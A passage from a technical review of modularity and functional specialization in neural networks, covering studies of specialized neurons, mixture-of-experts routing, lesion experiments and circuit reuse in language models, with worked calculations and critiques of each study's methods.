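Béna and Goodman measured how strongly each half, m, is linked to each digit, k, in three ways:

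- **Probing.** They froze the network and trained a new classifier to identify digit k from half m alone.
- **Ablation.** They trained a classifier on both halves together, then blanked out half m and recorded the loss of accuracy on digit k.
- **Correlation.** They kept digit k the same, varied the other digit, and measured how similar the activity of half m remained.

They rescale each score M(m, k) so that its baseline b becomes 0 and its maximum stays at 1. For probing, b is 0.1, the accuracy of guessing. The specialization of half m is the difference between its two rescaled scores, and that of the whole network is

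F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

where F₀ and F₁ are the values for the two halves. Suppose a classifier can identify a half's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 37% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.3, so F₀ is 0.6, F₁ is −0.6 and F is 0.6. If one half carries all the information about both digits and the other carries none, F is zero. The measure therefore misses some ways of dividing work. In networks where each half had its own output and the more confident half gave the answer, one half often made all the decisions while the other supplied context, and F was low.

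Specialization depended on the task as well as the wiring. It fell when the two digits matched more often, because a half that recognized its own digit could often infer the other. It rose when the digits were replaced with letters and the two halves' letters came from separate sets. With separate sets, learning to recognize one half's letters helps little with the other's.

When each half receives only one digit, specialization is partly trivial, because a half with no links to the other cannot carry information about the other digit. A harder test gave both digits to both halves. Specialization was weaker but still appeared, and it depended mainly on the number of neurons, arising when each half was too small to recognize both digits. A narrow layer of five neurons between the halves and the output also increased specialization.

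Csordás and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since networks that were too small for the task shared more weights between functions. Béna and Goodman's network had enough neurons for both digits if each half handled one digit, whereas the networks of Csordás and colleagues had too few weights overall, so different functions had to share them. Scarcity probably favours specialization only when it limits the parts of a network more than the network as a whole.

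Specialization also changed between time steps. With a steady image, it collapsed as soon as well-connected halves began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which bring new information at every step, it kept falling. If one digit appeared before the other, both halves began to process it, and the half with no digit of its own yet moved back towards its usual digit once that appeared. A probe or lesion at a single step could therefore find strong specialization or almost none in the same network, depending on the step.

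Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, study the same problem mathematically, using linear modules and simple datasets. They too stress that a modular architecture does not guarantee that its modules will specialize. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks trained to hold two independent items in memory. Although the task divides neatly, two predefined groups of neurons took on separate functions only when training also minimized the mutual information between them, a measure of how much the activity of one group reveals about the other. Without that term, individual neurons responded to both items. With it, the groups separated first in function and then in structure.

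### When each variable gets its own neurons

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) work out when a network should separate variables in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They call a network modular if each neuron responds to at most one variable, such as position or speed. This definition concerns single neurons, not groups of strongly connected neurons.

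Their theory covers a linear network that has to encode several variables and recover them perfectly. It makes the biological assumptions that activity cannot be negative and that the network uses as little energy as possible, where energy is the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights. The theory compares the energy needed to encode two variables, s₁ and s₂, in one mixed neuron with the energy needed to encode them in two separate neurons.

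A neuron that encodes w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ needs a constant, b, large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. Two separate neurons need constants b′ and b″ for the same reason. If the variables are uncorrelated and average zero, the rest of the activity cost is the same either way, so mixing is cheaper when

b² < b′² + b″²

Suppose all the weights are 1 and the data consist of four equally common points: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The separate neurons each need a constant of 1. The mixed neuron needs 2, because both variables can be −1 at once. Since 4 is greater than 1 + 1, separate neurons are cheaper. Now replace the points with (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each variable still ranges from −1 to 1, and the two are still uncorrelated, but their sum never falls below −1. The mixed neuron needs a constant of only 1, and 1 is less than 2, so mixing wins. (Other neurons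 in the network allow it to recover both variables.)

Variables get separate neurons if their extreme values occur in all combinations, or nearly so. In the full theorem, the condition must hold for every possible pair of weights and includes a term for correlation. For uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, the condition is met if a band stretched around the outermost data points on a plot encloses a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. The square formed by the first four points encloses the circle, but the diamond formed by the second four does not. Even strongly correlated variables can get separate neurons, as long as the corners of the square contain some data.

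Because the outermost points matter most, removing a single one can change whether modules form, as Dorrell and colleagues confirmed in simulations. This sensitivity is also awkward for the theory, because an extremely rare event would count as much as a common one if the network has to reconstruct every case perfectly. When the researchers allowed some error, the best solution ignored very rare points.

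They also tested nonlinear networks on a version of the old "what" and "where" problem. Each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region contained it and where in that region it lay. When all combinations occurred, hidden neurons encoded one variable or the other, but only if training penalized activity and weights and kept activity non-negative. Removing combinations at the corners produced neurons that encoded both. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or correlating the variables while keeping every combination, caused much less mixing.

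Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves, cos(ω₁t) and cos(ω₂t). If one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, some extremes never occur together. For example, cos(2t) is at its highest whenever cos(t) is at its lowest. The theory predicts mixed neurons in this case, and the trained networks had them. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, and the networks used separate neurons for the two waves. Ratios such as 2 to 3 leave gaps in the combinations that are too small to make mixing worthwhile, and these networks also kept the waves separate. Nonlinear recurrent networks followed the same pattern.

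Another recurrent network was trained to report its own position and its displacement from a reward. When the reward was always in one of two fixed places, neurons encoded a mix of the two variables. When even some of the rooms had randomly placed rewards, separate neurons encoded each variable. These results match two apparently conflicting recordings from rats, whose position-coding cells responded to rewards in one experiment and kept a purely spatial code in the other.

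The theory also helps explain why Driscoll and colleagues found visible clusters in networks with positive units but not in tanh networks. When activity can be negative, neurons don't need a constant to keep it above zero. Mixing variables within a neuron is then as efficient as separating them, so neurons that each carry one variable have no advantage.

Neurons can also appear to encode several variables when they encode only one. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. To an analyst who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to both.

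### Which pressures ordinary training supplies

Ordinary training meets only some of this theory's conditions. Many networks use ReLU neurons, whose activity is never negative, and many experimenters penalize large weights. But in the theory, only the penalty on activity favors separate neurons, and most training has no such penalty. Driscoll and colleagues did penalize activity, which may have helped their clusters appear in individual units.

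A connection cost is also mostly absent. The L1 penalty resembles one, but it did not make perceptrons more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Pruning is closer to Clune and colleagues' cost for each connection, and it had a positive effect in perceptrons, but it is optional. Penalizing connection length requires neurons to have positions, and neurons in a standard layer have none.

Training on a fixed set of examples in random order doesn't involve changing goals either. But a network that learns several tasks at once is under something like the pressure Espinosa-Soto and Wagner describe, because one set of weights has to behave differently under different conditions. A single-task classifier is under less of this pressure. The networks trained on faces and objects, or on many cognitive tasks, were under it without an extra training term, and they are among the clearer cases of functional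 specialization.

Most trained networks also have more capacity than they need, so researchers would have to deliberately impose the shortages that Béna and Goodman used. Researchers continue to add their own pressures toward modularity, as in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026). The combinations of values that occur in the data don't have to be imposed, since every dataset already has them, but for natural images or text nobody has a complete list of the variables to check.

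## Groups of feed-forward neurons in transformers

Zhang and colleagues set out to extend the findings on CNNs and LSTMs to pre-trained transformers. They asked whether feed-forward neurons with the same function belong to the same group, called an expert.

They studied two language models. T5 has an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes text, and its designers did not divide its feed-forward layers. Switch Transformer has a similar design, but every second layer contains built-in experts, 16 in the version they used. A small router scores the experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only one of them.

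The 2023 study divided T5's neurons after training, using a method from *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021). *MoEfication* sorted a trained model's neurons into experts using correlations among the neurons, then added routers that choose a few experts for each input. The converted models kept over 95% of their performance while using only 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Any one input therefore needs only a minority of the neurons, but this doesn't show that each group has its own function. The 2023 study used the grouping without the routers, so its T5 still runs every neuron.

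### Which neurons predict a function

Zhang and colleagues tested 576 sub-functions, each a yes-or-no classification. For 529 of them, the task is to tell which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Another 39 each involve telling true statements about one kind of fact from false ones, which the researchers made by swapping a name. The last 8 come from standard language tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

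To measure how well each neuron predicts each answer, they recorded the neuron's highest activation in every sentence, ranked the sentences by it, and calculated the average precision. This is the share of "yes" sentences among all those ranked so far, calculated at each "yes" sentence and then averaged. If four sentences rank as yes, no, yes, no, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. They also reversed the ranking and kept the higher value, because a neuron that becomes less active for "yes" sentences is informative too. They call the result the neuron's predictivity, which runs from 0.5 for a useless neuron to 1 for a perfect one.

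The best neurons in the trained models predicted the answers much better than the best ones in untrained models. In each layer, Zhang and colleagues assigned the top 1% of neurons to each sub-function. Sub-functions of the same kind shared more of these neurons than sub-functions of different kinds. However, some neurons ranked high for both facts and tasks, so the three functions do not have entirely separate neurons. A neuron's ability to predict the answers shows that it carries information, but not whether the model uses it.

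### Counting functional experts

A functional expert holds more of one function's neurons than expected by chance. If an expert has n of a layer's N neurons, and each of M sub-functions is assigned k neurons, the expert should hold about Mkn/N of these assignments by chance. Zhang and colleagues count an expert as functional if the probability of it holding as many as it does by chance is below 0.001.

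The table gives the share of experts that pass. For comparison, the researchers divided the same neurons into random groups of the same size.

| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, untrained | Random | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| T5, trained | Random | 0.252 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| T5, trained | MoEfication | 0.338 | 0.214 | 0.120 |
| Switch, untrained | Random | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
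| Switch, trained | Random | 0.226 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Switch, trained | Built-in experts | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.219 |

For word senses, the gap between experts and random groups in T5 is small. About 5.4 of the 16 experts in a layer pass, compared with 4.0 random groups. For tasks, about 1.9 experts pass and almost no random groups do.

So many random groups pass the word-sense test because it assumes that the sub-functions are independent, and with 529 of them even a slight excess of assignments over chance is significant. Suppose a layer has 3,200 neurons and the top 1%, or 32, are assigned to each sub-function. For the 8 tasks, an expert would have 16 assignments by chance and would need about 30 to pass. For the 529 word-sense pairs, it would have 1,058 by chance and would need only about 1,160. A single neuron in the top 1% for a quarter of the pairs could lift its group past that threshold.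 Untrained models are therefore too easy a comparison, and the relevant one is with random groups of trained neurons.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each sub-function separately, which avoids this problem. In T5, 3.0% of experts passed for a typical pair of word senses, 3.8% for a kind of fact and 3.9% for a task, compared with 0.1% of random groups. The neurons for one pair of senses are concentrated in experts almost as much as the neurons for one task, although the pooled test makes them look much more scattered. But these shares are only about half an expert per layer, so many sub-functions have no expert that passes in a given layer of T5. In Switch Transformer, the shares were between 10% and 14%, or about two experts per layer.

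### Disturbing the experts

For the lesion experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided each T5 layer more finely, into 96 experts. They ranked the experts by how well their neurons predicted four language tasks. They then added random noise to every neuron in the highest-ranked experts, but only in the last four layers, where neurons predict tasks best. Adding noise to 10% of the experts in those layers, about 3% of all the experts, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model no better than guessing.

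When more than 6% of the neurons were disturbed, disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons, even the most predictive ones. The same was true for five tasks not used in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues infer that the neurons in an expert cooperate. But their comparison did not include whole experts chosen at random, so disturbing any whole expert might cause the extra damage, whatever its function.

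The noise is also a crude lesion, because it adds false signals, even to neurons that would have been silent. If each neuron receives independent noise with a variance of 4, the value they used, the average squared change in the layer's output is

4 Σᵢ |vᵢ|²

where vᵢ holds the weights leading out of neuron i and the sum covers the disturbed neurons. Experts with large outgoing weights would therefore cause more damage regardless of their function.

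The result was much weaker in Switch Transformer. The experimenters restricted the router in the last four layers to either the functional experts for a task or an equal number of other experts. They then trained the routers and part of the experts' weights on 128 examples of the task. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 73.23% without restrictions, 74.45% with only the functional experts and 72.78% with only the other experts, which is just 0.45 points lower than without restrictions.

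On two of the seven tasks, the model did better without its functional experts than with all its experts. The differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of up to 4 points. But the functional experts did better than the others on all seven tasks, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two groups were equally good. The functional experts seem somewhat better suited to the tasks, but the model can do without them after brief retraining, much as the face and object network of Miao and Dobs recovered without its specialized filters.

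### When the groups form

Zhang and colleagues retrained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 5,000. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts by the average predictivity of their neurons and compared the rankings in successive checkpoints. The expert rankings had largely settled after about 15% of training (a rank correlation of 0.9), while the rankings of single neurons took until about 75%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers build a modular structure first and refine the functions of neurons later.

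Averaging could produce much of this difference. Suppose the lasting differences between neurons have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from differences between experts, and each saved copy adds independent fluctuations with a variance of 0.5. Single neurons' scores would then have a correlation of 1/1.5, or 0.67, between successive copies. Averaging over experts of 200 neurons reduces the variance of the fluctuations to 0.0025 but preserves the differences between experts, so the correlation rises to 0.98. Averaging over random groups would leave the correlation at 0.67, because it shrinks the lasting differences as much as the fluctuations.

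In this example, experts are more stable than both neurons and random groups, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though none of these forms earlier than the others. Their result is good evidence that experts differ from one another early in training, but weaker evidence that neurons acquire their functions later.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar pattern in two newer families of models. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to their layer's output on texts from one domain. Between successive copies of a model, the median correlations were 0.99 and 0.92 for experts but 0.94 and 0.84 for neurons. In one family, 89% of the neurons with the largest changes changed in the same direction on a second set of texts, so the changes were not just due to the choice of texts. After the first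 stage of the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, the rankings barely changed.

### How this compares with the evidence from CNNs

Like Hod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues compared groups of neurons with random groups. But Hod and colleagues lesioned their clusters, whereas Zhang and colleagues classified an expert as functional based on what its neurons predict. Their method is closer to the work that recorded from recurrent networks and grouped units by the tasks in which their activity varied.

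The noise experiment on T5 has an equivalent of Hod and colleagues' drop in overall accuracy but not of their class range, which measured whether a lesion affected some classes more than others. Zhang and colleagues disturbed the experts for tasks and then tested only tasks, so nobody knows whether T5 could still distinguish word senses or recognize true facts. Losing the tasks but keeping those abilities would be much better evidence of a module than falling to chance on the tasks alone.

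They also did not repeat the n-cut of Filan and colleagues or the shuffle test. Repeating them would be difficult because signals from one feed-forward layer reach the next mixed with the outputs of other layers. They did not train weight masks either, which Csordás and colleagues had tried on small transformers, so reuse remains untested in these two models. The study therefore extends the evidence for functional specialization to pre-trained transformers, but not the evidence on structural modularity or reuse.

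The study's design could also miss modules. All the experts in a layer have the same size, so a real module of 50 neurons would share its expert with unrelated neurons, and a module of 500 would be split across experts. The three functions overlap and may not match the model's own divisions. The researchers acknowledge that a different grouping might reveal stronger modularity.

Their method of dividing a model works only with ReLU neurons, which most current language models don't use, and they measured predictivity only in encoders, which chatbots generally lack. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to such models, including Llama2-7B and Llama-30B. They turned standard models into mixtures of experts for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) without adding any parameters. The groups are therefore useful for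 fine-tuning, but that doesn't mean each one has an identifiable function.

### Topics or types of word?

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues examined six current mixture-of-experts models, which have 60 to 256 built-in experts per layer and send each token to four or eight of them. Researchers disagree about whether these experts specialize by topic, by type of word or hardly at all.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 teams saw texts from different domains use different experts, while the Mixtral team saw little specialization. It also cites three studies in which a small set of experts handled most tokens in every domain. *What Gets Activated* (2026) finds both experts associated with particular domains, which respond mostly to content words such as "treaty", and experts with a large causal effect on the output, which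 respond more to function words such as "what" and "how".

Wang, Bhagia and Min (*EMO*, 2026) trained a standard model with 128 experts and grouped tokens by how the router assigned them to experts. The groups were mostly types of word, such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. When they kept only the quarter of the experts that the router used most for a given subject, accuracy on test questions about that subject fell by over 10 points. This is a large loss, because the full model scored only about 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Knowledge of a subject was evidently not confined to the experts used most for it.

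A small change in training produced a different result. The researchers restricted all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, while other documents could use other pools. Tokens then grouped by topic, such as health or US politics, and keeping a quarter of the experts lowered scores by only about 1 point. The complete model performed about as well as the standard one, though slightly worse on some tests. The researchers didn't specify which topics to separate, but these modules are only partly emergent because the shared pools, which the standard model lacks, encouraged separation by topic.

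### Narrower jobs

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks rather than handling particular topics or types of word. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical names. Herbst and colleagues gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most strongly to the output and asked it to describe the expert's role. A second language model used the description to decide which of 20 new passages had activated the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Half of the new passages had activated the expert, so choosing all 20 would have scored 0.67.

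They also wrote prompts meant to activate a particular expert and make it promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to that word, and the router did not select it on 80% of prompts written for other experts. This is weaker evidence than it appears. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an expert chosen at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The other 56 experts contribute nothing, so an expert needs little more than to be selected and have a positive effect to rank in the top eight.

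The descriptions are also based on the passages where an expert is most active, which may be more uniform than the other text it processes. For each expert, *RouterInterp (2026)* took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and found that they covered many unrelated subjects. Each expert also received text from the different parts of a large corpus in nearly the same proportions as they appear in the corpus. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets when it is most active could still do many other things at other times.

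### What the router responds to

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain why the router's choices need not follow human categories. The router multiplies a token's internal state, h, by a matrix P and selects the experts with the highest scores. The scores of two tokens differ by P(h₁ − h₂), so tokens with nearly identical states get nearly identical scores. Tokens with different states can also get the same scores if P maps the difference between them to zero.

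In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choice of experts diverged once the model began to write its answer, so an analysis of prompts alone would have found no specialization in those layers. The researchers did not find a comparable overlap in a model without the same style of step-by-step reasoning, which means it isn't a general property of mixture-of-experts models.

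They also compared the experts activated by solutions to math problems written by 60 models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected the most-used experts about as much as which problem it solved. All the problems were mathematical, so this doesn't rule out an effect of broader differences in topic.

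Training often includes a penalty for using experts unevenly, which also affects specialization. If the penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of each document towards many experts and works against specialization by topic. Two models of the same design could therefore differ in how much their experts specialize because their developers balanced the use of experts differently.

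### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues reconcile some of these findings by looking at neurons inside the experts. In each of the six models, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for texts from several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Two random selections of the same size would share about 6%.

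These neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but most experts process text from several domains. An expert can therefore contain many neurons for medicine and receive a disproportionate amount of medical text, yet still receive plenty of other text. Experts with an unusually large share of the neurons exclusive to a domain received 4 to 26 percentage points more of that domain's tokens.

Part of that relationship is circular, because a neuron's importance score rises when the router uses its expert more often. The researchers therefore corrected for how many tokens each expert received. The median correlation between an expert's share of a domain's neurons and the router's preference for that domain then fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, so the relationship is real but modest.

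Which neurons are important also depends on the text's format. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared about 35% of their important neurons, averaged over several selection sizes, while two samples in the same format shared over 60%. A group of neurons that appears to specialize in medicine may therefore specialize partly in medical exam questions.

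## Specialized units, features and circuits in large language models

A dense language model has no built-in experts and runs all its neurons on every token, so researchers looking for specialized parts have to decide where to draw the boundaries. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas. The test compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of invented words.

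### Language units

The experimenters gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded activity at the output of every block (one attention layer plus one feed-forward layer) and selected the units whose response was most clearly stronger for sentences than for non-words. A unit here is one of the numbers in a token's internal state, not a neuron inside a feed-forward layer. A Llama model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per state has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

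They lesioned these units in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. With the top 1% removed, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with meaningless fragments. When the same number of random units were removed instead, the models could usually still complete the saying. Removing even the top 0.125% had a large effect on three collections of language tests (0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units). Performance fell much more on judging grammar and sentiment than on two tests of inference.

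Units for other abilities were harder to find. To locate reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For social inference, they compared stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They then removed the top 1% of units from ten instruction-tuned models. As expected, removing the reasoning units hurt performance on difficult mathematics questions more than removing random units did, but only in three models. Removing the social inference units had the equivalent effect on questions about false beliefs in four. The study used one benchmark for each ability and only ten stories of each type, so the failures may reflect a poor test more than a lack of specialized units.

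The language result has a different weakness. Unlike some brain injuries, removing a model's language units does not separate language from reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't process a question, so it fails every task posed in words.

Some of the damage may not be specific to language either. All later layers read the same internal state, and a few of its numbers are unusually large. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed the two largest from GPT-2 small at every layer. The average loss on ordinary text rose by 4.2, which makes the correct next token typically about 67 times less probable. Removing two random directions raised the loss by only 0.1. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their language units with an equal number of random units but did not match the size of their activations, so the language units could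 include some that every function needs.

### Four domains in larger models

Han and colleagues looked inside the feed-forward layers of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × g

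where z₁ and z₂ are its activations on the two problems, and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the detail and the answer depends on it. This approximates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation between the two problems, without a separate run for every neuron.

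The top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average IoU of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means sharing roughly 23% and 6% of their neurons, whereas random sets would share 0.1%. The domains are therefore much better separated than the tasks within them, but they still overlap far more than chance. Clustering the tasks by overlap alone mostly recovered the four domains.

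The experimenters then lesioned the top neurons for each task and tested the model on all the other tasks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
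| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues report an average of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. About two-thirds of the within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, including many between similar arithmetic tasks. Weighting each domain equally lowers the within-domain average to about 19 points, which is still clearly higher than the cross-domain average.

The main experiment lesioned neurons by replacing each one's activation with its value on the other problem in the pair. This is a weak test of whether arithmetic depends on the language neurons. The questions 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same grammar, so the swap would hardly change the activation of a neuron that helps the model read them. But Han and colleagues found similar results when they set the neurons to zero or to their average activation, which removes the information that the swap preserves.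 After language lesions, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason.

AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show this separation. The two methods probably selected different things. Comparing sentences with non-words picks out anything that responds to meaningful text, while changing a noun from singular to plural picks out a much narrower part of language processing.

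Tasks in one domain also tend to share vocabulary, so overlap might reflect the words in a problem more than the reasoning it requires. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This result suggests that vocabulary alone is not enough to produce that separation, although GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than the other models.

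Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the wording more directly. They had five models calculate an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in numerals and in words. In another task, the models had to spell out the same expression without calculating it. For each task, the experimenters selected the most important connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They then kept the signals on one task's connections while the model performed another task, and replaced all the other signals with those from an altered problem. The score is

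F = (m_circuit − m_altered) / (m_normal − m_altered)

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer. If m is 4 normally, −4 on the altered problem and 2 with only the selected connections intact, F is 6/8, or 0.75.

The circuits for calculating in numerals and in words were similar. Spelling out an expression used a different circuit from calculating it, even though the input was the same. Finding the first step of 6 + 2 * 5 and finding the main word of a short phrase also used largely separate circuits, although both require working out a structure. The ability a task required therefore explained the overlap between circuits better than the task's vocabulary did.

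Han and colleagues suggest that models separate functions because this reduces interference between them. In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, a penalty on active neurons favoured separate neurons, but nothing in the training Han and colleagues describe penalizes active neurons. Interference could plausibly take the place of that penalty, although their study did not vary it.

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

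A model could process arithmetic separately from grammar and still learn several separate circuits for addition. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether GPT-2 Medium reuses components across two tasks that look unrelated but might need the same steps. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to supply "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them.

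The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads with their outputs on a different input, starting with the heads that directly affect the answer and working backwards. On the name task, the heads form three stages:

1. Some heads detect that "Robert" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer.

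The colour task also begins by detecting a repeated word, the object in the question, and ends with the same kind of copying. Between these steps, some heads point the mover heads towards the right object instead of away from the wrong ones. Of the 32 heads that are important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) are important for both.

GPT-2 Medium chose the right colour 49.6% of the time, while guessing among the three listed colours would give 33%. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do on the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because it shows that the later heads respond to the same signal in both tasks.

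The researchers chose this pair because they expected it to match, so 78% is not typical of two arbitrary tasks. They note that in GPT-2 small, a circuit another group found for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that the two yes-or-no tasks it compares could share the machinery for answering without sharing the reasoning that leads to the answer. The two GPT-2 tasks also both end by copying a word, though they share the earlier step of detecting a repetition as well. Within language, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that units are reused across several grammatical rules.

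### Addition in several contexts

Arithmetic allows a closer comparison with the small networks that learned the same addition twice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They described the model's activity in terms of learned features and traced how those features affect one another on a particular prompt.

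One addition feature in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. It is active for 36 + 59, and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet. The feature is like one entry in an addition table, so its reuse doesn't show that these contexts share every part of the calculation. The same study also found that one prompt in three languages used similar circuits (Willison, 2025).

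de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, measured reuse in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models additions and subtractions in numerals and in the number words of three languages. For each format, they selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the model's own answers. The last column of the table correlates a model's overlap with its accuracy in that format.

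| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeral circuit (IoU) | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An IoU of 0.145 means that the numeral and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, compared with 1% for random sets, so reuse is partial. On problems written in words, models also engaged the numeral circuit more when they answered correctly than when they didn't. This held for English in 12 of the 13 models. Answers were nearly always wrong when the circuit was barely engaged, and more likely, but not certain, to be right when it was strongly engaged.

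Kisako and colleagues found more similar circuits for numerals and words, possibly because they compared connections between whole components. Two formats can use the same connection into a feed-forward block but different neurons inside it. The measured overlap also depends on how many neurons are selected. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems, and found that the overlap peaked in a small group of the most important neurons, then fell as more were selected. A fixed threshold can therefore mix neurons shared across formats with neurons that serve only one.

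### Why small networks duplicated addition

Large models seem to behave differently from the LSTM that Csordás and colleagues trained on two additions. When large models don't use their circuit for adding numerals on a sum written in words, they usually fail. They have not learned a good second circuit for adding numbers in that format.

Training data could explain this. The LSTM was trained equally on both kinds of addition, so it had enough examples to learn each from scratch. Ordinary text probably contains far fewer sums in words than in numerals, which would leave a language model little chance to learn a separate adder for words. Testing this would require training models on texts that differ only in how often each format appears.

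The form of the input probably matters too, since the LSTM's two additions used separate input and output neurons. In a language model, sums written in numerals start from the same representations wherever they occur, but a sum written in words starts from different ones, which the model has to convert before it can use the numeral circuit.

Attention may help reuse by bringing the numbers together, but it isn't necessary. The recurrent networks of Lakretz and colleagues and of Driscoll and colleagues reused units or dynamics without it. These networks were also small, so reuse doesn't require scale either. Scale could increase or reduce reuse, because a larger model has room for more copies of a function but also has more functions to fit. In the scrambled-digit experiment, sharing increased when free weights ran out. The comparison of 13 models can't isolate the effect of size, because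 the models also differ in training data and design.

The methods also measure different things. A weight mask compares individual weights, but each attention head in GPT-2 Medium contains about 262,000 of them, so two tasks could use the same head and rely on different weights inside it. A feature can also be active in two contexts even if the model has a second route to the answer in one of them. None of these studies of large models included the closest equivalent of the double-addition test, which would be to train a mask for sums in one context, remove the weights it keeps, and check whether the model can still add in another.

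### Superposition

Heads and neurons may also be poor units for the search. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern of activity across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

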